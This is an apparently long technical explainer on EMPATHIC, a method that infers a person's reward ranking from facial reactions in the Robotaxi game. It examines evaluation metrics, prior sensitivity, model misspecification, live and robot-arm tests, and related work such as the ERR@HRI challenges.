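The entropy is 0 when the agent is certain of one ranking and ln 6 ≈ 1.79 when all six are equally probable. When two rankings are equally probable and the other four are ruled out, it is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Further events would not lower it, because this network's outputs never favor one of the two over the other.

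In Robotaxi, this remaining uncertainty does little harm, because the bus should head for passengers under either ranking. If it guesses wrongly about the other two objects, it pays only when it can't avoid both of them and chooses a parked car over a roadblock, which costs 4 extra. Kendall's τ gives a different impression:

| Ranking, best to worst | τ | What the bus heads for | True reward on arrival |
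|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger, roadblock, parked car | 1 | Passengers | +6 |
| Passenger, parked car, roadblock | 1/3 | Passengers | +6 |
| Roadblock, passenger, parked car | 1/3 | Roadblocks | −1 |
| Roadblock, parked car, passenger | −1/3 | Roadblocks | −1 |
| Parked car, passenger, roadblock | −1/3 | Parked cars | −5 |
| Parked car, roadblock, passenger | −1 | Parked cars | −5 |

Kendall's τ counts the pairs in the wrong order and weights them equally, so mistakes with different consequences can get the same score. Swapping the two bad objects scores 1/3, and so does swapping the passenger with the roadblock, but only the second mistake makes the bus drive into roadblocks on purpose and treat passengers as obstacles worth −1. Of the two rankings that score −1/3, one sends the bus after an object worth −1 and the other after an object worth −5.

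The two outputs at the start of this section lead to these mistakes. If the network gives −5 a probability of 0.6 and −1 a probability of 0.3 after a roadblock, it doubles the odds that roadblocks are worth −5. If it gives the 0.6 to +6 instead, it doubles the odds that they are worth +6. The binary loss penalizes the second output much more, in line with the harm it would do, but τ can be the same for both resulting rankings.

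This makes an average τ hard to interpret. Suppose two methods each find the true ranking for half of their observers. For the other half, the first method swaps the two bad objects, while the second puts roadblocks first. Both average 0.67, but every bus goes after passengers with the first method, and half of the buses go after roadblocks with the second. For their live trials, Cui and colleagues also report how often the most probable ranking led to the right behavior, which is more useful for judging an agent.

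Regret is a more general measure. It is the return, under the person's true rewards, that the agent loses by acting on its inferred rewards instead. If one object of each kind is equally close and the bus can reach only one, the regret is 0 for rankings that put the passenger first, 7 for those that put the roadblock first and 11 for those that put the car first. Regret depends on the map as well as the ranking, so it is harder to compare between tasks. τ is still a fair measure of whether faces contain information about the order, which is mainly what Cui and colleagues used it to test.

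### Same ranking, different decisions

Even an agent that knows the true ranking needs to know how much each object is worth to decide what to do. Suppose a roadblock worth −1 lies across the only route to a passenger, and driving around empty streets is worth 0. If the passenger is worth +6, driving through the roadblock gives a total of −1 + 6 = +5, so the bus should go. If the passenger is worth only +0.5, the ranking is the same but the total is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the bus should stay away.

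Distance also matters, because later rewards count for less. If the passenger is k steps beyond the roadblock, the trip is worthwhile only if the passenger's reward is more than 1/γᵏ. With γ = 0.95 and ten steps, that threshold is about 1.67. A reward of +6 is well above it, but an agent that knew only that passengers were the best objects on the map couldn't do the calculation.

A ranking of the three objects also doesn't show which are worth hitting. If passengers, roadblocks and parked cars were worth −1, −2 and −5, the ranking would be the same, but the bus should avoid all three.

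EMPATHIC avoids this problem only because its designers supply the three values, which is a strong assumption outside an experiment. A household robot might have to infer how much its owner minds a scratched floor compared with a late dinner, and nobody could list the possible values for it in advance.

The network also can't infer reward values that weren't in its training data. It was trained on reactions to winning $6 and losing $1 or $5, but not to winning 50 cents. In another task, an output of −5 would mean only that the person's reaction resembled those of people who had just lost $5 in Robotaxi. Cui and colleagues also tried their method on a robot that sorts recycling, where the rewards are +2 and −1. For that task, they removed the three-way classification and kept only a score for how positive the reaction looked. Such a score can help rank the robot's movements from best to worst,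 but it doesn't give the size of any reward.

An experiment could test whether faces show amounts by varying the payout between observers. Some might earn $6 for each passenger and others 50 cents, with everything else unchanged. If both groups reacted to pickups in the same way, more recordings of the same kind wouldn't help the agent decide whether to drive through a roadblock.

### Which reward functions can data tell apart?

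Some differences between reward functions don't affect what an agent should do. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) asked in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* which changes to the rewards always leave the best policy the same. One such change is multiplying every reward by the same positive number. If passengers, roadblocks and parked cars were worth 12, −2 and −10, the bus should drive as before.

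The other change they identified is potential-based shaping. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward of every move:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole route, the added terms are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Each positive term cancels with the next negative one, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The total reward of every route from the same starting point therefore changes by the same amount, so the best route doesn't change.

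Suppose a designer wants to encourage the bus to approach passengers. With potential-based shaping, the bus gets a bonus for moving closer and loses the same amount, apart from discounting, when it moves away. Without that loss, it could collect the bonus repeatedly by driving back and forth. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs in reward design to bonuses that don't come from a potential.

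They also proved that any other kind of change can make the resulting policy worse in some environments. Reducing a passenger's value from +6 to +0.5 while leaving the other values alone is one such change, even though it preserves the ranking.

Many reward functions can fit the same data, however much of it there is. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which reward functions various kinds of data can distinguish, assuming an unlimited supply. They also show that the remaining ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions that fit lead to the same result for the purpose at hand, such as choosing the best policy.

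Skalse and colleagues conclude that comparisons between stretches of behavior aren't always enough to choose a policy, even when the person comparing them never makes a mistake. In some environments, these comparisons can't distinguish between two reward functions that put every outcome in the same order and agree about which outcomes are worth 0, and such reward functions can have different best policies.

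Comparing whole routes can still reveal more than ranking single objects. If someone would rather hit a roadblock and then pick up a passenger than drive on empty streets, the passenger's reward must be larger than the roadblock's penalty. A ranking of the three objects doesn't show this, which makes it an especially weak guide when the values are unknown.

People who sometimes make mistakes can provide more information about rewards than people who never do. Skalse and colleagues consider a person whose choices between routes follow a Boltzmann distribution, as human choices do in Jeon and colleagues' model. With β = 0.5, this person would choose an empty street over a roadblock 62% of the time, and a roadblock over a parked car 88% of the time. Working backwards from these percentages gives differences of 1 and 4, which are the true gaps between the rewards of 0, −1 and −5. Someone who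 always chose correctly would produce 100% in both cases, which would leave no way to recover the sizes of the gaps.

This depends on people making mistakes in exactly the assumed way. Skalse and colleagues point out that many other kinds of error don't reveal reward amounts, and that people's choices are rarely perfectly rational or perfectly Boltzmann-distributed.

The same reasoning applies to faces, although Skalse and colleagues don't discuss them. If people frowned more often at larger losses, an agent that knew how the frequency depended on the size of the loss could estimate amounts by counting frowns. But if people frown as often at −1 as at −5, and don't react differently in any other way, even an infinite recording won't distinguish the two. We can't tell from EMPATHIC's recordings which is true, but the histograms for single gestures are similar, which is not encouraging for estimating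 amounts.

Differences in expressiveness may matter little if they scale all rewards equally. If one observer's reactions made every reward look half as large as it was, the agent could still choose the right policy for that observer, because halving every reward doesn't change which policy is best. The agent would go wrong only when it had to weigh that person's wishes against someone else's. In practice, however, a reserved person might hide small disappointments completely and show large ones clearly, so the rewards wouldn't all appear smaller by the same proportion.

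Learning from faces may also avoid a problem that Skalse and colleagues find when an agent learns rewards in one environment and uses them in another. Suppose a bus that turns left on an icy street reaches a passenger half the time and a roadblock half the time. With rewards of +6 and −1, the turn is worth 2.5 on average, but it would also be worth 2.5 with rewards of +5 and 0. Data on the turn's average value alone can't distinguish the two sets of rewards, and the difference matters once the ice melts and the driver can choose where to go. An observer who reacts after seeing where the bus ended up provides separate evidence about each outcome.

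A more direct way to learn how much better one outcome is than another is to ask people. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that people who train language models should do this. They prove that no algorithm using only comparisons between answers can reliably find the model people would most prefer. Comparisons don't show, for example, whether fixing a factual error in one answer matters more than improving the style of another. Whitfill and Slocum collected 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay for a better answer, and found that using them in training improved results on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard. In EMPATHIC's experiment, the designers instead set the dollar amounts themselves and recorded participants' faces.

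Asking for amounts can also produce worse data. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) studied judgments by online workers and found that comparisons gave more accurate estimates than numerical scores when the noise in the comparisons was low enough. People don't compare two items by scoring each one and subtracting, so their comparisons can be more accurate than their scores, even though a score on a 100-point scale looks more informative than a choice between two items.

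Something similar might be true of reactions. Judging which of two crashes upset the same person more might be easier for a network than assigning each crash a value, because the comparison would cancel out that person's usual expression. Such comparisons could help order the two bad objects, where EMPATHIC's evidence is weakest, but the agent would still need another source for the reward amounts.

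## How far do prior beliefs decide the result?

EMPATHIC's agent multiplies the evidence from people's faces by a prior, so a lopsided prior can outweigh a lot of that evidence. Cui and colleagues use a uniform prior in their main tests. In an appendix, they check whether the agent can still find the true ranking when its prior favors a different one.

The researchers ran the trained network on the 17 held-out episodes, one per observer, and pooled its outputs for all the collisions. They then drew collisions from the pool at random without replacement and used them to update the posterior. They did this 100 times for each of six priors and averaged the results. One prior was uniform. Each of the others gave one ranking probability p and split the remaining 1 − p equally among the other five rankings. The ranking given probability p was the true one, its reverse, or the "second best", which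 puts passengers first but swaps the roadblock and the parked car.

With enough collisions, the agent recovered the true ranking from four of the six priors. At least one of the priors presumably favored the true ranking from the start, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. The hardest prior to overcome gave the second-best ranking a probability of 0.9. Cui and colleagues conclude that the inference is sensitive to the prior, and they recommend a uniform prior unless the designer has a good reason to choose another.

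### Measuring recovery

One of their two measures was the τ of the most probable ranking, averaged over the 100 runs. It starts at 1/3 if the prior favors the second-best ranking and at −1 if it favors the reversed one. It doesn't reflect how sure the agent is, so Cui and colleagues also measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how far one probability distribution is from another. They compared the agent's belief with a target that gives each ranking m the probability

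t(m) = exp(λ · τ(m)) / Z

Z makes the six probabilities sum to 1, and a larger λ gives the true ranking a larger share. With λ = 3, a value chosen only for illustration, the true ranking gets 0.76, the two rankings with a τ of 1/3 get 0.10 each, and the other three share the remaining 0.03. If b(m) is the agent's probability for ranking m, the divergence is

KL = Σ b(m) · ln(b(m) / t(m))

| Agent's belief | τ of its top ranking | KL divergence, λ = 3 |
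|---|---|---|
| Certain of the true ranking | 1 | 0.27 |
| Split evenly between the true and second-best rankings | 1 or 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Uniform | 0 on average | 1.48 |
| Certain of the second-best ranking | 0.33 | 2.27 |
| Certain of the reversed ranking | −1 | 6.27 |

The two measures can disagree. An agent that is certain of the second-best ranking does better by τ than one that knows nothing, but worse by KL divergence, because it is confident and wrong. Even an agent that is certain of the true ranking has a KL divergence above zero, because the target gives the other rankings some probability.

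The target has the form of a Mallows model, a standard probability distribution over rankings. A ranking's probability falls by a constant factor for each pair of objects it orders differently from a central ranking, regardless of which pair it is. With three objects, τ = 1 − 2d/3, where d is the number of such pairs, so exp(λτ) is proportional to exp(−2λd/3). With λ = 3, each such pair divides the probability by about 7.4.

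### Why a nearly right prior is harder to correct

It may seem odd that the hardest prior favored a ranking with only one mistake in it. Working with the odds between two rankings makes the reason clear. In logarithms, Bayes' rule becomes a sum:

ln(posterior odds) = ln(prior odds) + Σ ln(likelihood ratio of each event)

The prior sets the starting log-odds, and each event raises or lowers them. If the prior gives 0.9 to a wrong ranking, the true one gets a fifth of the remaining 0.1, which is 0.02. The wrong ranking is then 45 times as likely as the true one, so the log-odds in favor of the true ranking start at −3.81.

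In the worked example, where each round has one collision of each kind, a round multiplies the odds of the true ranking over the second-best one by 5/3, which adds 0.51 to the log-odds. Against the reversed ranking, a round multiplies the odds by 7.5 and adds 2.01. These steps determine how many rounds the agent needs:

| Prior | Rounds until the true ranking is on top | Rounds until it has a 95% probability |
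|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 6 |
| 0.9 on the reversed ranking | 2 | 6 |
| 0.9 on the second-best ranking | 8 | 14 |

The reversed ranking is wrong about every pair, including the pairs that are easiest to tell apart from faces, so two rounds are enough to overturn it. The agent needs no more rounds to reach 95% than it would with a uniform prior, because telling roadblocks from parked cars takes longest, and by the time it can do that, the reversed ranking has almost no probability left. The second-best ranking is wrong only about those two objects, where the evidence is weakest. The outputs in the worked example are invented, but the evidence about these two objects is also weak in EMPATHIC's recordings.

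The number of rounds also depends on how the prior divides the remaining probability among the other rankings. Cui and colleagues divide it equally, but a designer could use a Mallows model as the prior, which gives more to rankings close to the guess. If the guess still has a probability of 0.9, each ranking that differs from it by one swap of neighbors gets about 0.047. When the guess is the second-best ranking, the odds against the true ranking fall from 45:1 to about 19:1, and the agent needs six rounds instead of eight. But when the guess is the reversed ranking, the agent needs six rounds instead of two, because this prior gives the true ranking almost no probability.

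A strong prior also takes more rounds to overcome if the designer discounts the evidence. Halving the weight of every reaction, to correct for grimaces that the agent counts twice, would raise the number of rounds from eight to 15.

### Too little evidence, or evidence for the wrong ranking

These calculations assume that the reactions favor the true ranking on average, which may not hold for some people. An observer might laugh at parked cars but scowl at roadblocks, although the cars lose them more money. If the network's outputs after a parked car were 0.3 for −5 and 0.5 for −1, instead of the reverse, each round would multiply the odds of the true ranking over the second-best one by 3/5. From a uniform prior, the agent would favor the wrong ranking by more than 20 to 1 after six rounds. A prior of 0.9 on the true ranking would only delay the mistake, and more video would make the agent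 more confident in the wrong ranking.

Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions, the posterior narrows to a limited set of candidates as data accumulate, even when the model is wrong. A correct model leaves only the truth, but a wrong one may leave several candidates whose posterior probabilities need not settle. In Robotaxi, this could happen if an observer's reactions favored neither order of the two bad objects on average. The log-odds would then drift up and down by chance, and the most probable ranking could keep changing.

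*Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) shows that, in a more general setting, the posterior concentrates near the candidates with the smallest KL divergence from the process that produced the data. These are the candidates whose predictions come closest to that process. This helps if the aim is to predict reactions, but a ranking can predict an observer's misleading scowls well and still be wrong about what the observer wants.

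Cui and colleagues don't say whether the agent failed with two of the six priors because it had too little data or because the network's outputs favored the wrong ranking. Their results suggest that too little data is the likelier explanation for the hardest prior. They used four kinds of prior, so at most three of the six can have favored the true ranking. The agent recovered the true ranking with the other four priors, so at least one of those four gave the true ranking no advantage over the second-best one. In that case, the network's pooled outputs must have favored the true ranking.

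But if Cui and colleagues used most of the pool, those outputs can't have favored it by much. The 17 episodes had 3,400 time steps in total and probably contained several hundred collisions. If the network had been as informative as in the worked example, 24 collisions would have overcome the hardest prior.

Pooling also hides differences between people. An agent in use watches one person, whose reactions may point the wrong way even if the average reaction points the right way. A separate plot for each observer, showing the log-odds of the two passenger-first rankings against the number of collisions, would help tell the two explanations apart. If the line climbs slowly, more data is needed. If it stays flat or falls, the network needs to be better. The 100 repeats can't be used to settle this, because they draw on the same pool in different orders. If they used all of it, every run with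 the same prior would end at the same posterior.

### How much damage a wrong model does

Most research on wrong models of people concerns their choices rather than their facial expressions. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares simulated people with various biases. Some biases made reward inference harder and others made it easier, but wrongly assuming that everyone made only random mistakes hurt inference far more than the biases themselves. In one example, a shortsighted person walks to a poor reward because they can't see a better one further away. An agent that assumes they saw both infers that the two rewards are worth about the same.

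*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts without noticing a cheaper one. If a robot assumes the shopper saw both, it infers that they prefer flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. In the worst case, such a mistake makes the robot update strongly towards the opposite of the true reward. Something similar could happen in Robotaxi if an observer smiled at their growing pile of poker chips without noticing that the bus had just hit a car.

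A model of the right kind can help even if its details are wrong. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) simulates a demonstrator who is still learning a task. An agent that assumed the demonstrator's behavior was fixed raised the probability of the true reward barely above 4%. Agents that allowed for learning but had one learning parameter wrong often reached at least 20%. This matters for facial expressions too, because people's reactions also change over time.

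*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) is more optimistic. It shows that, under certain conditions, the error in the inferred reward stays within a limit set by the KL divergence between the assumed and true models of the person. Any improvement to the model should then improve the inferred reward too. In tests with simulated biases and with real human demonstrations, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward. Nobody has checked whether the conditions hold for facial reactions.

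### Rankings with no probability at all

Enough evidence can make a ranking probable even if its prior probability is only 0.02, but no evidence can raise a prior probability of 0, because zero times any likelihood is zero. Kleijn and van der Vaart's result has the same limit because the posterior can only approach candidates within the support of the prior, and the truth may lie outside it.

A designer can give a hypothesis a prior of zero without meaning to. *AutoToM* (2025) infers people's goals and beliefs by having a language model propose hypotheses, discard the unlikely ones, and estimate the probabilities for a Bayesian update. Discarding a hypothesis keeps the calculation manageable but has the same effect as giving it a prior of zero. If the language model discards the idea that someone wants the bus to hit parked cars, the system can't recover that idea even if the person shows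 delight at every crash.

Even a uniform prior over EMPATHIC's six rankings excludes many possible preferences, such as minding both kinds of crash equally or not caring about roadblocks at all. If an observer has one of these preferences, the agent can only settle on whichever of the six rankings best fits their reactions.

### When the prior decides what the bus hits

Cui and colleagues tested the six priors on recordings in which the agent's belief did not affect the bus. They expect learning to go differently when the agent acts on its belief, because the prior then also affects which events the person can react to.

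An agent that starts with a probability of 0.9 on the second-best ranking heads for passengers and avoids everything else, so the observer reacts mostly to pickups. A passenger is worth +6 under both passenger-first rankings, so the observer's reaction to a pickup is equally likely under either. After a hundred pickups, the odds against the true ranking are still 45 to 1. The agent corrects its mistake only if it happens to hit roadblocks and cars. In three of Cui and colleagues' ten live trials, the belief settled on the two passenger-first rankings.

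If the agent starts with a probability of 0.9 on the reversed ranking, it drives straight at parked cars and gets many negative reactions. With the outputs from the worked example, each crash multiplies the odds that cars are worth −5 instead of +6 by 2.5, so five crashes, which would cost a paid observer $25, are enough to overturn the prior. The agent then has strong evidence that cars are bad, but none about whether to pursue passengers or roadblocks next.

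The agent may never correct a nearly right prior in live use, but such a prior does little harm because the bus still heads for passengers. The agent corrects a badly wrong prior faster, but only by making the mistakes that the person is supposed to prevent.

Theorists have studied this effect in Thompson sampling. At each step of this method, the agent draws one candidate at random from its posterior and acts as if it were true. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) proves for a special case that, with a poor prior, the total regret over T steps is at most proportional to √(T/p), where p is the prior probability of the truth. Lowering p from 1/6 to 0.02 makes this limit about 2.9 times as high. The worst cases in general are more severe, and sensitivity to a wrong prior can grow with the square of the number of steps, according to *Active Exploration via Autoregressive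 Generation of Missing Data* (2024).

These results assume that the agent observes its actual rewards, but EMPATHIC's agent sees only a face and may misread it. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) consider an agent that learns from the results of its own actions with a model that may be wrong, and point out that its behavior sometimes never converges.

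### Where a better prior could come from

A uniform prior also has a drawback, because the agent's first few choices are guesses. In Robotaxi, every object starts with an average value of (6 − 1 − 5)/3 = 0, so the agent has no basis for choosing a passenger over a parked car. Guessing is acceptable in a game but less so for a robot in someone's kitchen.

Earlier users are one source of something better. If N earlier users have known rankings and n of them hold ranking m, a simple prior is

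P(m) = (n + 1) / (N + 6)

Adding 1 to each count keeps every ranking's probability above zero. If all 17 earlier users held the same ranking, it would have a prior probability of 18/23, or 0.78, and each of the others would have 0.04. A new user with the second-best ranking would then need about six rounds of reactions to overturn the prior, assuming those reactions were as informative as in the worked example. EMPATHIC's observers can't supply such a prior, since they shared a ranking only because the experimenters paid them to. A designer would have to ask people with preferences of their own what those preferences were.

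Researchers who train reward models for language models also combine a prior with evidence from individual users. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) treats the probability that someone prefers one answer to another as unknown and gives it a Beta prior, which works much like a count of earlier choices. The model can then adapt to examples of new preferences without further training.

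A language model could supply a prior for a task that has had no users. *MAPLE* (2024) uses one to model a distribution over possible preferences, such as what a driver wants from a route, and updates it with the person's comments and rankings. In *QuickLAP* (2025), a language model identifies the task features that a person's remark refers to, and the system adjusts its prior over the reward weights accordingly. Neither system uses facial reactions.

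Language models seem better at identifying which factors matter than at weighting them. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a language model wrote a reward function for a simulated walking task. It correctly chose forward speed, upright posture and torso height, but combined them in a way that penalized walking faster than 1 m/s and rewarded not walking at all. A second, learned reward had to cancel part of this before it could help. A prior for Robotaxi could fail in a similar way, by correctly treating both kinds of crash as bad but ranking them in the wrong order.

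The names of options can also influence a model's choices too much. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) had language models choose repeatedly between three options with unknown payoffs. In one version, the options were fields with yields of 75, 50 and 25. The yields never varied, so trying each field once would have revealed the best. When the best field was called "Productive Grassland" and the worst "Arid Desert", OLMo-3.1-32B's regret was 1% of the maximum. When the experimenters swapped the two names, its regret was 97%, meaning that it chose the worst field almost every time. A standard algorithm that ignores names had a regret of 15%.

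Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also had a regret of 15% in the farming task, whether the names were helpful or misleading. But when it recommended clothes, its regret rose from 7% with helpful names to 56% with misleading ones. Each condition had only ten runs. The models also chose actions themselves, whereas a designer who asks a language model for six probabilities can cap them before the agent starts learning.

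In *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits*, Pershin, Golovanov and colleagues (2026) gave a language model less control by feeding GPT-4o-mini's reward predictions to an ordinary learning algorithm as extra data, with less weight than real observations. When the prompt asked how likely a user was to click on each news article, regret over 100 rounds fell from 32 to 26. With a more abstract prompt, it rose from 32 to 35. In a task about which mushrooms to eat, the predictions raised regret from 265 to 295. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

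Pershin and colleagues also tried lowering the language model's weight whenever its predictions were wrong, but on the news task this gave a regret of 33, slightly worse than using no language model. EMPATHIC's agent couldn't make the same check because it isn't given the true rewards. It could only compare the language model's predictions with its own readings of the person's face, and a disagreement wouldn't show which was wrong.

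In Robotaxi, a language model that knew the objects' names would probably guess the whole ranking correctly, so an agent could succeed without looking at anyone. Testing the reaction mapping would therefore require hiding the names or using a uniform prior. Cui and colleagues' advice to start with a uniform prior is clearly right for measuring what can be learned from faces.

For an agent in use, a designer could choose a prior that strongly favors passengers but treats either order of the two bad objects as equally likely. For example, each of the two passenger-first rankings could get 0.45, and each of the other four 0.025. The bus would then head for passengers from the start, and the reactions alone would decide whether roadblocks or parked cars were worse. If the observer hated pickups, and their face showed it as clearly as the parked-car reactions in the worked example, four pickups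 would be enough to overturn the agent's initial belief that passengers rank first.

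## How well does the method work in tests?

Cui and colleagues tested the reaction mapping on recordings of Robotaxi, in live sessions of the same game, and on recordings of people watching a robot arm sort cans. It did better than guessing in all three tests. But the live sessions were the only test with people whose faces were new to the network, and the can sorting was the only one with a new task.

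### Recorded Robotaxi episodes

For the recorded test, Cui and colleagues used the 17 episodes they had set aside, one from each observer. They trained the network on three quarters of the remaining video and used the last quarter to decide when to stop training. The agent then inferred a ranking from each held-out episode. Because training involves chance, two networks trained on the same data can produce different results, so the team trained four and averaged their τ values for each observer.

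The researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare the 17 averages with zero, the expected score for guessing. The test ranks the averages by size, ignoring the sign, and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones. The result was p = 0.0024, which means guessing would produce scores this good only about once in 400 tests. For networks trained without the gesture labels, p was 0.0207, or about once in 50. Both versions beat guessing, but this doesn't establish that the labels helped, because neither test compared the two versions with each other.

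A p-value also doesn't measure how large the advantage was. The network's p-value is lower than that of team member A, the best of the human proxies, but this doesn't necessarily mean the network did better than A. Averaging over four networks evens out some of the luck in each observer's score, which can lower the p-value without raising the mean.

All 17 observers also had the same true ranking, so the uneven mix of collisions could have helped the network beat guessing without using faces. An experiment could rule this out by paying half of the observers for crashes into parked cars and charging them for passengers. A network that ignored faces would then do badly with one half if it did well with the other.

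### Live sessions with new people

For the live test, Cui and colleagues trained one network on all the recordings and used its predictions to update the agent's beliefs, which determined where the bus went. Ten new people watched one episode each. Because the COVID-19 pandemic made laboratory sessions impractical, the researchers recruited friends and ran the test at home. They didn't pay these observers, although payment had been their main way of making people want a high score. They also skipped the practice session that earlier observers had.

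The paper describes the results differently in its main text and in an appendix:

| Result | Sessions out of 10 | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| Better return than a random policy | 9 | Main text |
| Positive return | 9 | Appendix |
| Return significantly higher than a random policy's | 8 | Appendix |
| Rankings that lead to the best behavior were the most probable at the end | 7 | Main text |
| Belief settled on the two passenger-first rankings, with low entropy | 3 | Appendix |

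A bus that turns at random hits each kind of object about equally often. The rewards for the three kinds are 6, −1 and −5, which add up to zero, so the bus's average return is about zero. Beating that average is therefore nearly the same as earning a positive return, which is consistent with the two counts of nine.

A single random episode would still end above zero about half the time. If the chance of success were 50%, the probability of at least nine successes in ten would be 1.1%, and of at least eight, 5.5%. Cui and colleagues report p = 0.0134 from a binomial test but don't say which count it refers to or what chance rate they assumed. That p-value would fit nine successes and a chance rate of about 51%.

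Return is a lenient measure of what the agent learned. Nine buses earned a higher return than a random one, but only seven sessions ended with the right behavior ranked first. At least two buses therefore earned money even though the agent's final belief was wrong. They may have picked up passengers earlier in the episode, before the belief changed.

The count of seven is better evidence of inference. Two of the six rankings put passengers first, so an agent that picked a ranking at random would have a one-in-three chance of pursuing the right object. It would succeed in seven or more of ten sessions only about 2% of the time. The agent probably learned something from the observers, but ten sessions are too few to show how often it would succeed with others. The result is compatible with a true success rate from about 35% to 93%.

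In four of the seven successful sessions, the agent rated a passenger-first ranking most likely but hadn't ruled out the others. That uncertainty matters little for a bus that follows its best guess, but more for a robot that has to determine whether it has enough evidence to act without asking. Cui and colleagues call the support for their hypothesis moderate, which seems right.

The researchers suspect that the lack of payment and practice made the results worse. But the setting may have improved them. Friends of the researchers could have guessed that the bus was responding to their faces, especially once its driving changed, and begun to smile or frown on purpose, which would have made their feedback explicit. A useful control would be to run the same agent on video of a different person watching a different episode. If it still found the passengers, the faces would not explain its success.

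### A robot that sorts cans

In the third test, a robot arm moved objects from a table into a recycling bin. The observers earned $2 when the arm recycled an aluminum can and lost $1 when it recycled anything else. Fourteen of the 17 Robotaxi observers each watched seven episodes, drawn from eight movements that the researchers had programmed by guiding the arm by hand. Each movement took less than 20 seconds and ended with a return of +2, 0 or −1.

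The Robotaxi network couldn't do this job unchanged. Its window covers the few seconds after a collision, while people watching the arm may react as it reaches for an object, grasps it and carries it to the bin. Cui and colleagues therefore treated each movement as one long action and assumed that all the reactions to it came from a single opinion. The version of the network trained only to tell positive from negative rewards gave each moment a positivity score. The score for movement i was

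Sᵢ = average over observers of (average over moments of the positivity score)

They ranked the eight movements by this score and compared the result with the true returns. Kendall's τ was 0.70 (p = 0.034). This is better than it looks, because eight movements with only three possible returns must include ties, and under the usual correction even a perfect ranking can't score above 0.87.

The scores ranged from 0.045, for a white box, to 0.163, for a movement in which the arm handled a red bottle and then a can. The three highest-scoring movements all involved cans. A movement with a yellow can came sixth, behind movements with a red bottle and a brown box. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because some movements ended with nothing in the bin.

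Much of the method's success came from averaging over observers. Each movement had about 12 viewers, so averaging would have reduced the noise from their individual quirks by a factor of about 3.5 if those quirks were independent. A household robot usually has only one or two people to learn from. Cui and colleagues plot a separate τ for each observer, but they test only the pooled ranking for significance.

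The test also skipped the Bayesian update. The agent ranked whole movements that people had already watched, rather than inferring what a can or a bottle was worth and planning with those values. The ranking is useful for choosing among those movements, but a robot can't use it to decide what to do with an object it hasn't handled yet.

### What the three tests cover

| | Recorded Robotaxi | Live Robotaxi | Can sorting |
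|---|---|---|---|
| Observers | 17, all in the training data | 10, all new | 14, all in the training data |
| Task | Same as in training | Same as in training | New |
| Pay depended on the agent's score | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agent changed its behavior during the session | No | Yes | No |
| What it ranked | Three kinds of object | Three kinds of object | Eight movements |

None of the tests combined new people with a new task, though a network trained in a laboratory and shipped in a product would have to handle both. Each change could make the other harder to handle, because the network may rely on having learned that a familiar person's pout means nothing, or how long after an event in a familiar task to look for a reaction.

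The tests also leave out people who want something other than what the experimenters paid for. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their test tasks resemble the training task, that an action in Robotaxi has few long-term consequences, and that the observers had nothing to do but watch. In ordinary life, people are usually busy with their own tasks, so an agent must also work out whether a frown concerns it.

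No one appears to have published a replication of any of the three tests. *REACT* (2024) provides two datasets that record people's reactions to robots and their deliberate evaluations over time. It reports preliminary evidence that a reaction is easier to interpret with the history of the interaction, which EMPATHIC's network doesn't have.

### The ERR@HRI challenges

The closest thing to a shared test of this kind is ERR@HRI, a series of competitions in detecting robot errors from people's behavior. The organizers release some recordings, hold back the rest, and compare the teams' predictions on the ones they held back. *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (2024) mentions facial expressions, speech and body language as possible cues when explaining the purpose of the series.

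According to Parreira and colleagues, who organized the 2026 ERR@HRI challenge, the 2024 edition used 89 sessions in which 23 people talked with a robotic well-being coach. Teams had to detect the robot's mistakes, the user's awkwardness and breakdowns in the interaction. The 2025 edition used 101 sessions in which 42 people worked on five tasks with a social robot or a voice assistant. It distinguished between errors from the system's point of view and errors from the user's. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (2025) reports that nine teams registered and two submitted models, both of which beat the organizers' baseline.

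These results provide little evidence about how well the method works on faces, because both datasets included speech. Telling a voice assistant that it has misunderstood is a much clearer sign than a frown. The 2026 edition is more relevant because teams had to rely on video of viewers' faces.

One of its near-chance baselines shows why accuracy alone would be misleading. About 87% of the test clips showed someone watching a failure. F1 combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it detects, and a perfect score is 1. The organizers' network had mostly learned to answer "failure", so it scored 0.892 for failures but only 0.113 for clips without one. The average of the two scores is 0.502, and a program that always answered "failure" would get about 0.465.

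Three of the nine teams that signed up beat a baseline, but Parreira and colleagues don't report those teams' scores. The baseline is weak, so a model that beats it could still be of little practical use.

### Which helper do players prefer?

In the EMPATHIC study, the experimenters used payments to give observers their preferences. Candon, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences for Their Behavior*, studied preferences that people already had. They recruited 360 people online to play Space Invaders, a game about shooting rows of descending enemies, and recorded them through their webcams. They kept the data from 194 people, excluding those who withdrew, had poor internet connections or produced too little usable video.

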